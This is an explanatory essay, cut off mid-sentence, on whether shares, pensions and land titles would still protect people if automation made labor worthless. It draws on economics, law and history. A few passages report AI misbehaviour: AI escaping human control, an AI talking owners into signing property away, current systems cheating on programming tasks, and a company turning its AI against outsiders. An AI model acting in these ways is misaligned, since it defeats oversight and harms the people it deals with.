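# Would property rights and capital ownership still protect people after their labor loses value?

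## What shares, pensions and land titles are made of

Most adults today live on their own wages, a family member's wages, or benefits that governments finance largely by taxing wages. If machines came to do nearly all paid work, most people would have to live on what they own or are owed: shares, savings, pensions, houses and land. Economists call a person who lives this way a rentier, and they call the fraction of total income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers the capital share.

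The question supposes that human labor comes to earn little because machines do the same work for less. It also supposes automated enforcement, meaning that machines do the policing, soldiering, record-keeping and adjudication, without people who could refuse orders. Either could happen without the other. If wages collapse but judges and police officers are still human, owners can live off their property much as rentiers always have, and the harm falls mainly on those who own nothing. If machines take over police work but labor keeps its value, an angry population can still strike. The hard case is when both happen, because most people could then no longer exert pressure by striking or by refusing orders.

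Decisive AI is an even stronger assumption than automated enforcement. It means AI that gives its holder, or the AI itself, enough advantage that no coalition of others could stop it. Automated enforcement can exist without decisive AI. A dozen states could automate their courts and armies and still check one another, and an elected government with robot police could still lose an election and leave office. If decisive AI existed, owners would keep only what its holder let them keep.

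A retired American couple might own a $300,000 house with no mortgage and have $100,000 in an index fund, which holds a small share of every company on a list such as the S&P 500. They might also receive a public pension of $20,000 a year. Their net worth, as usually calculated, would be $400,000. That figure leaves out the pension, although a fund paying out 4% a year would have to hold $500,000 to produce the same income.

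### The index fund

A share is an entry in a register, and in the couple's case the entry is not in their name. A company on an American stock exchange keeps a list of its shareholders, usually through a transfer agent. For most listed shares, the name on that list is Cede & Co., the nominee of the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for the financial industry. The depository keeps its own list of the banks and brokers whose shares it holds, and those firms keep lists of their customers. An index fund adds more layers, because a custodian bank holds the shares for the fund and the couple own units of the fund, which are recorded in their broker's books.

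The entry confers an income claim, which is the right to payments such as dividends, rent or a pension. It also confers a control right, which is the right to decide how an asset is used, for example by voting the shares. In practice, the couple have only the income claim, because the fund's manager votes the shares, though some managers now let investors choose from a set of voting policies.

Shareholders have no right to a dividend until the company's board declares one, and if the company fails, they are paid only after its employees, its lenders and the tax authority. Once a dividend is declared, the company pays the depository, the depository credits the custodian, and the money passes through the fund and the broker to the couple. Software already does nearly all of this. People matter when one of these firms doesn't pass the money on, because then a customer can sue, a judge can rule,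 and an officer of the court can seize a bank account. Few disputes get that far because every firm in the chain expects the court to enforce payment. Automated record-keeping would therefore change little for shareholders, but automated judges and court officers would be new.

Most ways to break this chain don't look like theft. Directors can keep the earnings inside the company for decades. They can also sell its best subsidiary to a friend at a low price, or issue cheap new shares to insiders, which shrinks the claim behind each old entry in the register without changing the entry. A legislature can raise the tax on dividends. Whoever controls the depository or the broker can freeze an account. Expropriation, meaning the taking of property from its owner without full compensation, either openly or by changing the rules that give it value, can happen without any change to the register.

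The couple can also sell units, and in practice they would have to, because large American companies have lately paid dividends of a little over 1% of their share price, or about $1,200 a year on $100,000. But the price a buyer will pay depends on the future payments he expects through the same chain, so if investors start to doubt a link, the price falls long before that link breaks.

### The house

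A land title is also an entry, in the deed records of an American county or, in England and Wales, in a national land registry. It protects the owner only if the state will enforce it. If strangers move into the couple's house while the couple are away, the couple can go to court and show their deed, and the judge will order the strangers out. If the strangers stay, sheriff's deputies will remove them and their belongings.

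Those deputies are people, and occasionally they refuse to carry out evictions. In October 2008 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, suspended foreclosure evictions because his deputies were removing many tenants who had paid their rent and did not know their landlords had defaulted. While the suspension lasted, banks with valid titles could not take possession. Automated enforcement would remove this kind of refusal, which protected occupants against owners in Cook County and might also protect small owners against a predatory state.

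People who live in a house they own depend on fewer others to benefit from it than the owners of any other asset do. The house shelters them without anyone having to send them anything, and anyone who wants to deprive them of it has to remove them. A landlord also depends on a tenant with an income, and if labor earns little, that income has to come from something other than work.

Even so, the couple need cash to keep the house. At a property tax rate of 1%, they owe the county $3,000 a year, more than twice what the index fund pays in dividends. If they don't pay, the county can place a lien on the house and eventually force a sale, and the same deputies who would have removed the strangers would evict the couple. The pension now covers the tax. If it stopped and the couple sold fund units to replace it, the fund would last about five years, assuming no growth, and the house would be at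 risk soon after.

### The pension

The word "pension" covers two quite different arrangements. A funded pension is a pool of shares and bonds. In a "defined contribution" plan, the pool belongs to the worker, and the claim works like the index fund, with the same intermediaries and weak points. In a "defined benefit" plan, an employer promises a fixed income and sets money aside to meet it, so the retiree also depends on the employer to top up the fund if it falls short.

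The couple's public pension is the other arrangement, a promise that the government pays out of current taxes. Under Social Security, the American system, employers withhold a payroll tax from wages and add a share of their own. The Treasury collects the tax, and a standing appropriation by Congress moves an equal sum to a trust fund that pays the benefits. The trust fund keeps any surplus in government debt, so its reserve is a claim on the Treasury. If wages shrink, payroll tax revenue shrinks too, and the money can run short without any official breaking a promise. Congress would then have to tax something else to keep the checks going, most obviously income from capital.

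The US Supreme Court largely settled whether retirees can force Congress to pay their Social Security benefits in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor came to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and became eligible for an old-age pension in November 1955. In July 1956 the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party from 1933 to 1939. Under a 1954 law, deportation on that ground ended his benefits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says he lost $55.60 a month and had paid Social Security taxes from the system's beginning until he retired. A district court ruled that the government had deprived him of an accrued property right. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by five votes to four, according to Oyez, an archive of the Court's cases.

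Justice John Harlan's majority opinion, which Justia reproduces, is based on how Social Security works. A worker's benefit depends on his earnings record and on conditions that Congress sets, not on how much tax he paid. His interest is therefore "noncontractual", unlike that of someone who bought an annuity with his own premiums. In the original act, Congress had also reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal any provision" of it. Harlan thought this clause only made explicit what such a program needs, because its terms rest on economic forecasts that will be partly wrong. In his view, treating benefits as accrued property rights would deprive the system of the "flexibility and boldness" to adjust.

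Harlan wrote that the Constitution's Due Process Clause still protects retirees from arbitrary treatment, but a court may step in only against a classification "utterly lacking in rational justification." The majority accepted as justification that benefits paid to someone abroad do not add to purchasing power at home, and held it irrelevant whether Congress had actually reasoned that way. A general cut after a collapse in payroll-tax receipts would easily pass this test.

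The house and the fund have firmer legal protection, because the Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The $20,000 depends mostly on politics, which has so far protected it fairly well. In 1983, with the trust fund close to empty, Congress raised the retirement age for future retirees and began to tax part of better-off retirees' benefits, but it kept paying people who had already retired.

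### Income, control and influence

Nestor's case also shows that income, control of the asset behind it, and political influence (some say over the rules the state makes and enforces) are separate things, which talk of "ownership" tends to blur. A person can lose one and keep the others. Nestor lost an income. There was no asset behind it for him to control, only a tax, and as an alien he had no vote with which to defend himself.

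The couple get income from their fund but don't control the companies in it. A founder may hold special shares that carry most of the votes in a company that pays no dividends, so he has control but currently gets no income from it. A foreigner who buys American shares directly gets dividends and a vote at the annual meeting, but can't vote for Congress, which decides how heavily to tax him. A retiree who owns nothing and lives on a public pension has only political influence to rely on, and shares it with every other voter.

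Influence works more slowly than the other two, so its loss is easy to miss. Owners who lose it still receive their dividends and hold their titles at first. The harm may come later, when somebody proposes a new tax, a new class of shares or a new condition on benefits and the owners can do nothing about it. A lack of influence does not always lead to harm, since foreign shareholders have collected American dividends for generations. But they have done so in a country that wants foreign capital and has human judges, and it is unclear how safe they would be without either.

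### Who owns what

The couple are better off than most. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* describes the official quarterly estimates of how much wealth each group of American households holds, meaning what they own minus what they owe. Beren (2026), in *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, reports each group's share for the second quarter of 2026. Mint's *The gap between the rich and the very, very rich*, a Wall Street Journal article on the same data, puts total household wealth at nearly $186 trillion and the number of households in the top 0.1% at roughly 137,000. These figures give the averages below.

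| US households, by wealth | Share of household wealth | Average per household |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | about $44 million |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | about $5.5 million |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | about $980,000 |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | about $63,000 |

The bottom half is about 68 million households. Their net worth averages $63,000, but many own next to nothing or owe more than they own. Most of the group's wealth is equity in mortgaged homes, which makes it fragile. Beren notes that the group's share of total wealth fell below 1% after the housing crash.

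Claims on companies, the assets most likely to gain if the capital share rises, are even more concentrated. The bottom half held 1.1% of shares and mutual funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The richest tenth own about 87% of household stock wealth, according to Fed figures in Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so when the stock market adds $100 to household wealth, they gain roughly $87 and the bottom half gains about $1. Pensions reduce this gap only slightly. The bottom half holds 5.2% of defined contribution pensions (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026) and 2.7% of defined benefit pensions (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Bottom 50%*, 2026). None of these figures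 includes Social Security, which is the largest claim many American households have and which Harlan declined in his opinion to call property.

All of these shares are estimates. The Fed divides up national totals using a household survey it runs every three years, and projects forward between surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) released its 2025 survey only in October, so the mid-2026 figures presumably still rely on the 2022 survey. An error of about a percentage point in the shares at the top would not change the conclusion about those at the bottom.

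Most of the world has less to fall back on than the poorer half of Americans. The richest tenth of the world's population own 75% of its wealth and the poorest half own 2%, according to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, as summarized in the Irish Examiner's *Just 0.001% hold three times the wealth of poorest half of humanity*. Fortune (2026) puts the top 0.001% at 56,000 people, which implies that the report counts about 5.6 billion people, evidently adults, and that the poorest half is about 2.8 billion. Bloomberg's *World’s Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts the average wealth of that half at about €6,500 ($7,550) each. Invested at 4%, with every link in the chain intact, that would pay about 83 cents a day.

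## The view that owners will be richer than ever

The figure of 83 cents a day assumes a return of 4%. In an economy run by machines, capital might earn several times as much, and then even modest owners could become rich if they kept what they own. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel give a widely discussed version of this argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns, until a war or a wasteful heir breaks up the fortune. Trammell and Patel think Piketty's argument is wrong about the past but will hold in the future.

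### Capital that no longer needs workers

Those who hold this view reason that capital and labor have so far needed each other. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as hammers accumulate, each one earns its owner less and labor becomes more valuable. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to the owners of oases in a desert. Any one of them can gain by digging another well, but if they all dig until water is abundant, its price falls by a larger proportion than the quantity rises, and together they earn less than before. Robots that can swing the hammers would remove this limit on owners' income.

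Economists often describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A × [a × Kᵖ + (1 − a) × Lᵖ]^(1/p), where p = 1 − 1/σ

Y is the economy's output, K its stock of capital, L the amount of labor, and A the level of technology. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily firms switch between capital and labor. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using about 20% more equipment per worker, σ is about 2.

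In a competitive market, a unit of capital or labor earns what one more unit would add to output. Working this out for both inputs and dividing one total by the other gives

capital income ÷ labor income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)ᵖ

If σ is greater than 1, p is positive, so the ratio grows without limit as capital per worker grows, and the capital share tends to 1. If σ is less than 1, p is negative and the capital share tends to 0. If σ is exactly 1, the share stays at a however much capital there is. The table gives the results when capital per worker quadruples, starting from a capital share of one third and with no change in technology.

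| Capital per worker quadruples | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | up 33% | up 78% |
| Wages | up 78% | up 33% |
| Total income of capital owners | down 56% | up 167% |
| Capital share (was 33%) | 11% | 50% |
| Income per unit of capital | down 89% | down 33% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is 2, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker would raise capital's share of income to 83%, and a ten-thousandfold increase would raise it to 98%.

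Wages rise in both columns, so pay can rise even as labor's share of income shrinks. Extra capital stops raising wages only when machines are perfect substitutes for workers (σ is infinite). A worker then earns no more than it costs to have a machine do the same job, so pay falls as machines get cheaper.

As the last row shows, each unit of capital earns less as capital accumulates, even with σ at 2. The owners' total income rises only because they have four times as much capital. Someone who owned 100 shares and spent all the dividends would be worse off. They would gain only if better technology, the A in the formula, raised the return on all capital. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen, and think interest rates after full automation will probably be many times higher than 5%.

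Nearly all the evidence on σ comes from economies that still needed workers. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that capital does not easily replace labor, at least in the United States. They also note that the capital share in rich countries long stayed between 20% and 40%, which would be a strange coincidence if σ had been well above 1. Because past estimates can't support their case for the future, it depends on the claim that firms will eventually be able to buy a machine that does, or closely replaces, whatever a worker does.

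People might still prefer some things because a human made them. Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, tests his premise against this possibility. He shows that even a mild taste for live concerts could in principle push the labor share toward 1, because once people have a great deal of everything machines make, they would rather have a concert ticket than another doubling of the rest. He doubts this will happen. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have argued that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers, but other people then invented cars and telephones. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing things that compete with concerts for money and, above all, for time. He concludes that the taste for human work will probably slow the fall in the labor share without reversing it. This is a judgment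 about tastes and inventions centuries ahead, and he describes his arguments as "of varying rigor".

Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but argues that the share need not approach 100%. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for workers, or capital to keep growing faster than labor forever. Investors keep adding machines only while a new one earns enough to cover its loss of value and to reward them for waiting. Albrecht puts the reward at 3% to 5% a year. Advanced AI hardware could lose about 30% of its value a year, mostly because next year's model makes this year's obsolete. A new machine would then have to earn at least 33% a year, however many already existed. If returns fell below that, capital would stop accumulating, perhaps with its share of income at 70% or 80%.

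If the economy grew tenfold and labor's share fell from two thirds to 20%, total wages would still be three times what they are now, and most people could still live on their wages. Albrecht's argument shows that easy substitution is not enough to make wages collapse. They could still collapse if AI became cheap enough to meet his threshold, and he concedes that robots that build robots would lower it.

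### Who gets the larger share

Trammell and Patel measure inequality by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. They put the coefficient at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. They think it would go higher, to perhaps 0.95, because people with little wealth tend to hold the wrong kind of assets. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

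The wrong kind of asset is mainly housing, which is the main asset of the poorer half of Americans. An ordinary house isn't used to build computers or robots, and its value comes mostly from an aging building or from being near other people. Trammell and Patel expect both to matter less. The retired couple have three quarters of their net worth in their house, which would gain little from the boom, though they would still have somewhere to live.

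If the couple's $100,000 in the index fund came to earn 20% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would produce $20,000 a year, as much as their public pension. But they get most of their cash by selling units, and Trammell and Patel warn that share prices may fall even as dividends rise. When new investments pay more, buyers will give less for a share that pays a given dividend. The couple would do best to wait for the dividends to grow, but that is hard when they have to pay property tax this year.

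The ratio between two fortunes changes faster when the gap between their growth rates is larger. If one fortune grows continuously at 5% a year and another at 7%, the ratio of the second to the first grows over 50 years by a factor of e^(0.02 × 50), or about 2.7. The average household in the top 1% now has about 440 times as much as the couple have in their fund. If its wealth grew 2 percentage points faster a year than the fund, it would have about 1,200 times as much after 50 years, even if the couple and their heirs never spent any of the fund.

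A rival version of the argument assumes that everyone earns the same return, so the gaps stay as they are. In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, the blogger L Rudolf L (2024) worries less about the size of the gaps than about people losing any way to cross them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the work people are paid for.) He argues that talent is currently hard to buy. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an airplane. After AGI, anyone able to pay for the chips could run copies of an outstanding AI researcher, and an investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. People who start with talent but no money would lose their main route to wealth, and those already rich would stay ahead.

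In the best case, he pictures "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil and a high standard of living for everybody. People would have an income but almost no influence beyond their own social circle. He also argues that states would have much less reason to look after people whose work they no longer needed, which would put that income at risk too.

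Scott Alexander responded in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He restates the argument more sharply, as the claim that if everyone has equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return and the distribution of wealth freezes. He then lists eight reasons it might not freeze. The one he finds "pretty likely" is that governments stay in charge and voters lose patience with immortal, unemployed plutocrats. A tax that held the return on capital below the economy's growth rate would eventually level fortunes. He also imagines a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, of $50,000 a year at a time when investments grow a thousandfold in a year. A person who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later.

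Unlike the couple in that calculation, someone who owns nothing would earn nothing from capital, whether the return was 20% or 100,000%. Trammell and Patel estimate that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. To start saving, a person in that position would need wages, a gift or a payment from the state, and if wages had collapsed, only gifts and state payments would be left. Perfectly secure property rights would not help him, and might hurt him if they prevented the tax that could pay for his income.

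Alexander thinks private generosity would be enough even in the bad case. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he calls capture by oligarchs a "tiny shoreline" between extinction and abundance. He notes that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth, and jokes that the worst outcome would be owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. A calculation in L Rudolf L's essay also supports this view. If American billionaires gave 1% of their wealth to foreigners, that wealth would have to double about 16 times before the gifts came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. An economy that doubled every few months would get there within a decade. But recipients would have no claim to this income, and could do nothing if the donors or their heirs stopped giving.

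Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up with rich ones. Over about the past 75 years, they have on average grown faster than rich countries, because imported machines and methods made their underused labor much more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that if machines can run without that labor, national incomes will stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country starts with. Natural resources would help only a little, because they earn about 5% of world income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

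### Shares that small savers can't buy

The 2-point gap in the example above could come from the kinds of company small savers can own. Index funds buy only listed companies, but much economic growth comes from young firms that expand very fast while still private. At that stage, founders, early employees and a few large investors hold nearly all the shares. Suppose a company's value rises from $1 billion to $100 billion before it lists, and then to $200 billion. Investors who bought in at $1 billion and kept their shares would have 200 times their money if later share issues did not dilute their stakes, while an index fund would at best double its money.

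Trammell and Patel report that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. They give a reason to expect the trend to continue. Outsiders can't easily value a company when most of its worth lies in unproven technology rather than in buildings and machines, and publishing the details would help competitors. Small investors therefore offer less for the shares than a large investor who can send experts to examine the company. Companies accept the drawbacks of listing because it lets them raise money from the public, but if a few people held nearly all the wealth, the public's savings would hardly justify listing.

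Small savers have some indirect access to private companies. A listed company can own part of a private one, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, so anyone with an index fund has a small stake. Banks also lend their depositors' money to private firms, although the depositors earn only interest. AI might also make it cheaper to value such firms and to pool small sums. Trammell and Patel think these forces could narrow the gap in returns but probably won't close it, and they don't expect the poor ever to earn higher returns than the rich. Even a gap of half a percentage point a year would increase the ratio of the larger fortune to the smaller one by 28% over 50 years.

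### Taxing capital everywhere

Trammell and Patel propose Piketty's remedy, a global tax on capital that rises steeply with wealth. It has to be global because investors can shift their money between countries. If someone has equal amounts invested in two countries and one raises its tax, he can't ship his factories abroad, but he can put all his new investment in the other country. At a return of 5%, he would have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the other after about a decade, and at 100% it would take only a year. Robot factories could also go almost anywhere, because they wouldn't need a trained workforce nearby.

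A country's output now depends largely on its population, so tax havens have small economies and larger countries can easily threaten them. If growth were automated, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow all the others combined and could ignore their threats. Trammell and Patel consider gentler measures, including heavier taxes on large inheritances, easier rules for listing companies, and a minimum that the rich must spend each year. They also consider taxing land and minerals, which no owner can move abroad. But that tax can't raise more than those resources earn, which is 5% of income and too little to hold down inequality. They admit that a capital tax would slow growth more than it does now, because growth would depend on saving.

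Albrecht thinks the tax would hurt the people it is meant to help. If savers insist on 5% after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, they will invest only in projects that earn at least 10% before tax. Projects that earn between 5% and 10% never get built. Capital shrinks until the owners' after-tax return is back where it was, and workers produce less and earn lower wages because they have less capital to work with. A global agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it could not stop them from consuming it instead of reinvesting. The more easily machines replace workers, the more the tax reduces capital. He argues that Trammell and Patel's theory of inequality relies on capital responding strongly to returns, while their tax works well only if it doesn't.

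This is a strong objection during the transition, when most people still live on wages. In Albrecht's model, the tax lowers workers' total pay by more than it raises in revenue, so they would end up slightly worse off even if they received all the money. The objection is much weaker once wages have collapsed, because a tax can't lower a wage that is already close to zero. Someone who owns nothing and has no job gains from any tax that funds an income for them, even if it makes the economy smaller.

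The objection is also weaker against a low tax than a high one. It might take a very high rate to stop the richest from pulling ever further ahead, but a much lower rate would keep everyone else comfortable. If the economy were 100 times its current size and nearly all income went to capital, a 1% tax would raise roughly as much as today's entire output. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point in *Dos Capital*, but adds that somebody must still be able to collect the tax.

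### What the model assumes about property

That condition leads to the most common objection to the argument. In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, calls it odd that AI could become so capable and still be "governed by property laws as commonly understood in 2025." He thinks it more realistic that such an AI would escape human control. If it stayed under control and brought abundance, he would expect people's understanding of property to change considerably.

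Thompson also asks why it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material needs. But robots that could supply everyone would do so only if their owners wanted it or a government required it. Mowshowitz tells people who trust markets alone to spread the gains that prices would fall, but anyone without enough capital would still starve.

Mowshowitz lists the unstated assumptions that Trammell and Patel's argument needs: humans keep owning most of the capital, they invest sensibly even though AI can outthink them, and everyone respects private property indefinitely, up to the ownership of galaxies. He agrees that inequality grows without limit under these assumptions, and calls this "basic math," but he doesn't believe the assumptions. He notes that if AIs could own property, they would soon hold most of it, and that a steep wealth tax is already a mild way of not respecting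 property.

*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is blunter and describes property rights as "entries in government databases that are already routinely ignored." Much of it concerns the force behind those entries, but it also argues that an AI that obeyed every law of contract could still persuade people to sign their property away, because it would negotiate far better than they could. The couple could then lose their fund by selling it for too little, even if their title to it was secure.

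The best available reply is in a comment under the essay, apparently by Alexander. AI companies try to train their systems to follow a written specification that requires them to serve users, obey national law and defer to some form of corporate control. If that training works, and superintelligent AI arrives before anyone has time to replace this approach, the new systems will start out working within existing law. Company heads and politicians are mostly rich and have little reason to overturn the order that made them so. Money could stay valuable simply because nobody managed to organize a revolution while so much else was changing. Other commenters objected that present systems still cheat on programming tasks they are trained to do honestly, and that a company as a whole might turn its AI against everyone outside it.

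The reply gives reason to take continued ownership seriously as one possible outcome, which is all the comment claims. But it relies on how companies train AI and on what powerful people want, and neither is in the production function. Trammell and Patel say they aim only to explore what follows from Piketty's model in a world where capital drives growth. The model assumes that property is secure, so its results can't be evidence that property will be secure.

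Small differences in the yearly risk of losing property greatly change an owner's long-term prospects. Suppose an owner has a fixed chance each year of losing everything, whatever the cause. If that chance is 2%, he has a 36% chance of still owning his fortune after 50 years, but if it is 5%, he has only an 8% chance. The elasticity of substitution can't be used to tell which figure is closer to the truth. A rising capital share might even increase the risk, because capital would be almost the only thing in the economy worth taking.

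## The view that property is only as strong as its enforcers

Whether an owner's yearly risk of losing everything is nearer 2% or 5% depends largely on who could take the property and what holds them back. Some philosophers and economists think that in the end nothing else protects an owner. Applied to AI, their argument has four premises:

1. People own something only as far as someone will keep others off it, by force if necessary.
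2. Anyone strong enough to protect property against everybody else can also take it.
3. A party that strong leaves property alone only while taking it would cost more than it brought in.
4. Worthless labor and automated enforcement would remove most of those costs.

If all four are true, most people would keep their shares, pensions and houses only for as long as the enforcer wanted them to.

### Hobbes and the sovereign

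The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic defense of the first two premises in *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that nothing belongs to anyone where no common power keeps people in awe, and a man has whatever he can get for as long as he can keep it. Property begins when people submit to a sovereign, who assigns each of them a share and punishes anyone who takes another's. Hobbes concluded that a subject's title holds against every other subject but not against the sovereign, because the title would not exist without the sovereign's force.

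Hobbes also explained why even strong people would want a sovereign. The weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or with help from others, so nobody is safe without a sovereign to keep the peace. Someone whose AI could defeat everyone else would not have this reason to want peace.

Boyce and Bruner (2009), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, turn this reasoning into a formal model. Each player can spend resources on growing corn, on guns, or on a common security system. Guns protect a player's own corn and help him steal his neighbors', whereas security protects everyone's corn, including from him. If the players make all these choices at once, nobody contributes to security. A king who taxes them to fund it can end the fighting completely, but he can then keep everything that peace has added. The players can manage without a king if they commit resources to security before they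 decide how much to spend on guns. This works only if their land is productive enough for the size of the group, because in a large group each member is tempted to let the others contribute.

### The California gold rush as a test

California in 1848 came close to Hobbes's state of nature. James Marshall found gold there nine days before Mexico signed the treaty ceding the territory to the United States. In February the military governor, Colonel Richard Mason, abolished the Mexican rules for acquiring mining rights without replacing them. The economist John Umbeck used the episode in *The California Gold Rush* (1977) to test how people handle property when no government assigns it. He later summed up this view of property in the title of an article, *Might Makes Rights* (1981).

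Umbeck assumed that anyone will steal if they benefit from it. He predicted that miners would not establish exclusive claims while gold-bearing land was plentiful, because negotiating and defending such claims takes effort and resources. As land became scarcer and more valuable, they would agree on who owned what and put more into keeping others out.

The evidence fits this prediction. In 1848 there were at most about 10,000 miners, and within six months the known goldfields covered more than 10,000 square miles. Umbeck found no agreement from that year that gave anyone exclusive rights to a piece of ground. By the end of 1849 California had about 107,000 people, and miners were holding meetings, measuring the ground with tape and assigning claims. As long as a man worked his claim, the others would help him drive off anyone who tried to "jump" it. Umbeck collected nearly 200 of these agreements,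 and in every case the miners had set the terms by majority vote.

He attributes majority rule to force. If miners are about equally good with guns, the larger side will usually win a fight, so they may as well vote instead. On one river bar, miners without claims came to outnumber those who had them, called a meeting, and voted to cut every claim to forty feet. A miner who was there recalled that the owners were "powerless to resist."

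Sutter lost his claim because he had even less force behind it. He paid the local Native Californians $200 a year in goods to respect his property around the mill. He also asked Mason for a legal right to the land, but Mason refused. Sutter and Marshall still charged miners up to half the gold they found. They later lowered the charge to a third, then dropped it after a party from Oregon refused to pay in the summer of 1848.

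The federal government had legal title to the goldfields, but the miners controlled the land and decided who got the gold, which Grossman's *The Creation of Effective Property Rights* calls an effective property right. They spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on ditches and sluices, and sold rich claims for thousands of dollars each, while they were still legally trespassers. In 1866 Congress allowed them to buy full title for $5 an acre plus the cost of a survey. By 1867 only four claims had a federal title, and gold production hardly changed. Most miners evidently thought a federal title added little to the rights their neighbors already enforced.

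Other historians doubt that the claims were so secure. Clay and Wright (2004), in *Order Without Law?*, show that the mining codes covered the rights of claim jumpers as much as those of claim holders, which led to chronic insecurity and litigation. McDowell (2024), in *Gold Rushes Are All the Same*, describes the claims of 1848 and 1849 as barely more than rights of use. Both findings are compatible with Umbeck's main point, that a claim had value only to the extent that other miners would back it.

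Umbeck has more trouble explaining why the camps were so peaceful. McDowell finds the miners remarkably law-abiding, and Umbeck agrees that there was little violence in 1848. He also reports that nearly every miner carried a gun, so they may have deterred one another. But Lavoie, in *A Court of the People*, writes that few guns reached the diggings because most miners left theirs in San Francisco to lighten the load. If Lavoie is right, something other than fear of a gunfight kept order. Still, the miners' own arrangements did not fully replace a state. Economists found that state institutions significantly reduced crime in the mining areas of the American West, according to a summary of their work by the Aix-Marseille School of Economics (2019).

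### Why rulers have held back

Rulers usually leave their subjects some property, even if any ruler strong enough to protect it could also take it. The economist Mancur Olson offered an explanation in 1993 by comparing two bandits. A roving bandit takes everything a village has, because the next bandit would take whatever he left. A bandit who settles in the village and keeps the others out does better by taking only part each year, even if he doesn't care about the villagers. They will plant more if they can keep some of their harvest, and he can tax the next harvest too.

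Suppose subjects would produce Y if untaxed, and their output falls in proportion to the tax rate t. They then produce (1 − t)Y, and the ruler collects t(1 − t)Y. If machines instead produce Y regardless of what the subjects do, the ruler collects tY. The table shows the results when Y is 100.

| Tax rate | Output that depends on subjects | Ruler's revenue from it | Left for subjects | Ruler's revenue if machines produce everything |
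|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 19 | 56 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 75% | 25 | 19 | 6 | 75 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A ruler gets the most revenue from a 50% tax rate if he depends on his subjects' work, and from taking everything if he doesn't.

The ruler's incentive to limit taxes would disappear well before labor became worthless. Let s be the fraction of output that depends on the subjects' willingness to work, t the tax rate, and Y the output without taxes. Output is then (1 − st)Y, and revenue, t(1 − st)Y, is highest when t = 1/(2s). If three quarters of output depends on the subjects, the ruler's best rate is 67%. If only half does, his best rate is 100%, because he gains more by taking all of the machines' output than he loses when people stop working. If he could tax machines separately, he would take all of their output from the start and continue to tax people's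 work at 50%.

Subjects also contribute savings. Albrecht objects to a capital tax because owners stop investing when they can't keep the return. A ruler therefore has some reason to spare investors even after he has no reason to spare workers. But this protects investors only while he needs them to invest, and a ruler with AI to choose projects and robots to build them could probably reinvest the proceeds himself.

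Even a ruler who taxes moderately can change his mind, so people hesitate to lend him money. Some rulers have dealt with this by giving up part of their power. Douglass North and Barry Weingast described the best-known case, England's, in 1989. The Stuart kings had forced subjects to lend to them and had dismissed judges who displeased them. In 1672 Charles II stopped payment on much of the Crown's debt. After the revolution of 1688 drove out James II, the new monarchs could not raise taxes without Parliament, where many members belonged to the classes that lent to the government. By the early 1700s, monarchs could no longer dismiss judges at will. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and over the following decades the government borrowed at much lower interest rates.

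Economists call this a credible commitment, a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. The revolution may have mattered less to ordinary owners than to the government's lenders. In 1996 the economic historian Gregory Clark found no break around 1688 in the returns on private land and capital, which suggests that private property was already fairly secure.

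The new king, William III, had good reason to keep his promises because Parliament had helped replace one king and could replace another, and he needed its money for a war with France. Boyce and Bruner recount that King John similarly accepted Magna Carta's limits on his power to tax and seize property in 1215, after some 2,000 earls, barons and knights marched on London. If machines both fought for a ruler and produced his income, he would have little to fear from such a march and little need for a parliament's money.

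### When taking pays

An enforcer comes out ahead by taking property if

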